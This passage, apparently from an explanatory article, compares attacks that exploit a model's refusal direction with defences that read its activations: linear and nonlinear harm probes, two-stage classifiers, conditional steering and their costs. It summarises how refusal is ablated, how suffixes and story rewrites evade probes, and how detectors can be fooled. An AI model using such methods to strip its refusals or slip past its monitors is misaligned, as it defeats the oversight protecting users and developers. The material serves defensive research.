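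|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0% |
| Standard search | 76% | 0% |
| Searches aimed at the direction | 76–91% | 0–9% |
| Direction removed from the activations | 98% | 54–62% |

Aiming at the direction looks like a large improvement by the first measure, almost as effective as removing the direction, but it achieved little by the second. The first measure is a poor guide to danger, because even with no attack, 39% of the answers contained no refusal phrase and none was harmful. The suffixes may have lowered the component while also damaging the model's understanding of the request, since a search aimed only at the direction does nothing to prevent such damage. The standard search also failed by the second measure, so the small amount of computation may have limited the results too.

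Cakar and colleagues report that larger models resisted their attacks, but they compared sizes using a separate search method that does not target the direction. Attacks succeeded 58% of the time on Gemma 3 1B, 34% on the 4B version and 0% on the 12B version. The rate was 100% on the 270-million-parameter version, which had stopped writing coherently. The comparison judged failure only by whether the reply contained a refusal phrase, so another measure might give different results. Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread refusal over more directions. Larger models may also have had better safety training, or the search may have needed more computation. The separate method was about 33 times as fast as the standard search, so the main speedup in this work came from searching more efficiently, not from knowing the direction.

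Success rates depend much more on the model than on these adjustments. Wertheizer and colleagues searched for suffixes directly on undefended models and succeeded on 5% of requests with Llama 3 8B and 77% with Mistral 7B. Suffixes transferred from other models succeeded about 1% and 34% of the time, respectively. The rates also depend on the requests and judges used. Yu and colleagues, who used different ones, had measured 27% for suffixes on Llama 3 8B. A model that resists suffixes can still be vulnerable to other prompts. In Wertheizer and colleagues' tests, an attack that rewrote requests in ordinary language succeeded on 50% of them with the same undefended Llama 3.

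An attacker who can edit a model has little reason to use the direction to search for prompts, because removing the direction is simpler and worked better in all three undefended models that Yu and colleagues tested. An attacker who can only send prompts to a closed model cannot calculate its direction. They could optimize a suffix to suppress the direction in an open-weight model and hope that it also works on the closed one, but neither Ball and colleagues nor Cakar and colleagues tested whether targeting the direction makes suffixes transfer better.

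The refusal direction is most likely to help someone attacking an open-weight model that runs on another party's server. The attacker can download a copy of the model and calculate the direction, but can only send prompts to the version on the server. Ball and colleagues' experiment matches this situation most closely, and in it the direction produced about eight extra successes per thousand attempts.

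## Does the same linear structure help defenders?

A company that runs a model can read and change its activations as easily as an attacker who has downloaded one. It can monitor the component that directional ablation subtracts, $\hat{r}^\top x$, as a warning signal or increase it to steer the model. Developers can also use the direction in training, by anchoring it during fine-tuning or hiding it as INSEP does, but monitoring and steering work on a finished model while it answers.

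A probe can flag a harmful request even when the model fails to refuse it, because the probe needs only that the activations contain information about harm, not that the model acts on it. For example, Kwon's harm probe still gave high scores to harmful requests that the model answered because of prefilling.

### A weighted sum and a threshold

A linear probe turns an activation $x$ into a score between 0 and 1:

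$$p = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Developers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labeled examples, so that harmful ones score high and harmless ones score low. They then choose a threshold. Suppose the activation is (2, 1), the weights are (0.6, 0.8) and $b$ is −1.5. The weighted sum is 2, adding $b$ leaves 0.5, and $\sigma$ turns this into a score of 0.62. A threshold of 0.5 would flag this activation, but one of 0.9 would not.

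The model already computes $x$ to write its answer, so the probe adds only the weighted sum. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate four-billion-parameter model over the same text would take about 8 billion per token, or 21,000 times as many.

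Such estimates leave out some overhead. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) calls its near-zero figure a lower bound because it excludes the memory for storing activations and the time for moving them. Alfano, Stein and colleagues measured the overhead on a working system at Reflection AI in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). With 64 simultaneous users, a probe that shared the model's processors reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

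### Probes compared with a second model

Alfano and colleagues built their probe to detect people using Reflection AI's model Beam for hacking. The probe is a small nonlinear network with about 350,000 parameters and a running memory of earlier tokens. They compared it with Kimi K3, a large language model from Moonshot AI, which read the text and rated how harmful it was. They tested both on 6,282 long records of models using tools, divided into chunks such as a single request or action. They set the threshold for each so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless records in a separate validation set.

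| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Records with harm detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless records flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe was much better than Kimi K3 at finding where the harm occurred, but only slightly better at telling which records contained any. It was trained on more than a million labeled chunks from the same sources as the test, while Kimi K3 was given only written instructions. On short, isolated requests from another benchmark, the probe detected 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 detected 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. So the probe takes little compute to run, but its accuracy depends on a large and expensive set of labels.

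The probe also flagged most of a collection of attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. Counting flagged attacks as blocked would reduce the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had developed these attacks without the probe in place, and the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.

### Why developers put a probe first

When harmful use is rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 100 of every million conversations are harmful. A probe that detects 94% of these and flags 5.4% of the rest would raise about 94 correct alarms and 54,000 false ones. At the 0.56% false alarm rate for coding sessions, it would still raise about 60 false alarms for each correct one. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful content. When Alfano and colleagues aimed to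 flag only 1% of harmless records, the share of harmful chunks detected fell from 93.1% to 65.0%.

Developers therefore often use the probe as a first stage and send only the conversations it flags to a slower, more accurate classifier. If $f$ is the share of conversations sent on, the cost is

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{probe}} + f\, C_{\text{classifier}}.$$

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, puts a probe's compute at roughly 0.1% of the main model's and a large separate classifier's at 25%. The 0.1% is illustrative because the real figure is confidential. If the probe passes 5.5% of conversations to the classifier, the two together use 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%, of the main model's compute. The study's best linear probe, used alone, was about as accurate as a separate classifier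 2% of the main model's size.

Anthropic later tried a two-stage system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, the linear probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier run on every exchange. The second stage averages the probe's score with the classifier's, which works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

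Hired testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to break this system, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on a previous system without a probe. At the earlier rate, they would have found about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so the improvement may be luck. The result is better evidence that the probe saved computation without making the system noticeably easier to attack.

The later stages can still make monitoring use a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer the company uses to monitor its own AI agents, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and another automated investigation. SecurityWeek reports that the probes check every token the model produces. The new monitoring adds about 20% to OpenAI's use of computing power, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about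 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Most of this probably comes from the other layers, since probes use little computing power elsewhere.

### Is a straight line good enough?

A linear probe scores one activation at a time, and a conversation may contain hundreds of thousands of them. Averaging the scores can hide a short harmful request in a long document, while taking the highest score lets a few odd tokens cause a false alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compares ways of combining the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The selected probe passes each activation through a small nonlinear network, takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average. The table's last column gives a weighted error over nine test sets that counts false alarms on everyday prompts most heavily.

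| Classifier | Long prompts with attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 8.6% |
| Selected nonlinear probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 2.0% |

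The selected probe was clearly better than both linear ones, and nearly matched Gemini at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But another nonlinear probe, which took a weighted average over the whole prompt, missed 87.9% of the attacks in long prompts. How a probe combines its scores therefore matters at least as much here as whether each score is linear. Google has since put probes based on this work into its public Gemini products.

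Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, tested the shape of the boundary more directly. A linear probe's boundary is flat: every activation on one side counts as harmful. They also tried a boundary shaped like a cone, which counts an activation $z$ as harmful if

$$(z-a)^\top \hat{\varphi} > \lVert z-a \rVert \cos\alpha,$$

where $a$ is the tip of the cone, $\hat{\varphi}$ is the direction of its axis and $\alpha$ is the angle between the axis and the side. With the tip at zero, the axis along (1, 0) and an angle of 45 degrees, the point (3, 1) is inside the cone and (3, 4) is outside. A flat boundary that flags every point whose first number is above 2 would flag both.

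The curved boundary was not clearly more accurate than flat ones. On Qwen 3.5 9B, the best cone method averaged 96.7% accuracy across categories of harm. Flat boundaries, usually two per category, averaged 97.0% in the 13 categories with results, ranging from 94.9% to 99.0%. The cone tended to do better in categories whose harmful examples pointed in similar directions. The cone becomes flat at an angle of 90 degrees, and simple training often pushed the angle to that value, so Uehara and colleagues had to train the axis and the angle in separate phases.

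A sparse autoencoder had first transformed the activations nonlinearly, so these flat boundaries were not flat in the original activation space. The test examples also resembled the training data, and nobody was trying to evade the classifier. The results suggest that a flat boundary is enough to classify familiar examples when the features are good, but not that it would withstand an attacker.

### Steering towards refusal

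A defender can also push a model towards refusing by adding to its activations the direction that attackers remove. A June 2026 study of seven model families found a similar effect from shifting the scores of possible next tokens instead of the activations. A shift one way overcame refusals, and the reverse shift made the models more resistant to jailbreaks without retraining.

Joad and colleagues found that the same steering also makes models refuse harmless requests more often. Steering every conversation would therefore make models safer but less useful, and steering strongly enough makes their output incoherent.

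Conditional steering partly avoids this drawback. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) used a linear probe to score each prompt and added the refusal direction only when the score passed a threshold. Their main model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a continually updated memory instead of using attention. On prompts with an added compliant opening, attack success fell from 98.0% to 5.0%. It also fell in a recurrent model, a hybrid and two transformers.

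Steering added no protection beyond what the probe provided, since a system that gave a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fired did just as well. An operator who only wants to block harmful requests has little reason to steer, though steering might produce a more natural reply than a stock message.

In the same experiment, amplifying the direction that the probe used to detect harm did not control refusal, so the researchers steered with the difference in means instead. A probe gives more weight to whatever distinguishes the two groups most reliably, which may not be what the model uses to decide whether to refuse. The argument that detection takes little compute therefore doesn't depend on refusal having a single direction.

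Similar structure in different models can save defenders work. Bosco and Srinivasan found that rotating one model's activation space aligned it well with another's. When they had few labeled examples for Falcon-Mamba, a harm direction carried over from Llama detected 11.4 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than a direction trained on those examples alone, at the same 5% false alarm rate. But attackers could also remove a refusal direction carried over in this way to make the second model comply.

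### New prompts and determined attackers

A probe is trained on particular examples, so its error rates can change a great deal when the prompts change. Using a single threshold, Alfano and colleagues flagged 5.4% of harmless records overall, but the rate was 2.5% for their own synthetic data, 6.9% for data from real use and 19.3% for data from one outside supplier, though the last figure is very uncertain. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* found that a direction fitted to one kind of compliance worked in new scenarios but not on a different kind of compliance.

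Bosco and Srinivasan saw the same weakness when they tested a probe on harmful and harmless prompts with matching wording. The probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99% of the time. On the hardest category, the figure was only 78% when they left that category out of training. More varied training data should help, but it can be expensive. For Kramár and colleagues, training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they looked for a design that could learn from short prompts alone.

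One remedy is to add a question about the text and probe the model's activations as it processes the question. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends this when computing power is available, because such probes need less training data and generalize well. However, the main model has to process the extra question, which raises the overhead from 0.1% to 3% in illustrative figures from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues.

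Attackers can also change their prompts to evade detection. When another model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the selected Gemini probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Bosco and Srinivasan tested suffixes optimized with the detector in place. On Falcon-Mamba, the probe flagged all 100 attacked prompts and only 1% of attacks succeeded, but the same kind of attack weakened the detector on a transformer. Brugere and colleagues note that activations can be reshaped to evade such detectors while the model's behaviour stays the same.

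### Who keeps control of the probe?

When a closed model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer has most of the advantage. Users cannot read the probe's scores or switch it off, and the developer can limit how many attempts they make and retrain the probe after an attack. Linear structure helps the developer on every request, but in experiments by Ball and colleagues, knowing the refusal direction helped prompt attackers very little.

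A fine-tuning service weakens this position somewhat, because the customer's training can change the activations that the probe reads. The developer has to check that the probe still works on the altered model and fit a new one if it doesn't.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can also run a probe alongside it. Alfano and colleagues cite a monitor of this kind for Kimi K3. Users of the hosted service cannot remove the probe, but they can download the model and either use their own copy to prepare attacks or run it without a probe.

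Even if the developer includes a probe in the download, the user can delete it or ignore its score, which usually takes less effort than removing refusal from the weights. Like RefusalGuard, the probe helps only people who want to keep the model safe.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer require monitoring for every user, only for those who still use its servers. This change can come within days of a model's release. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
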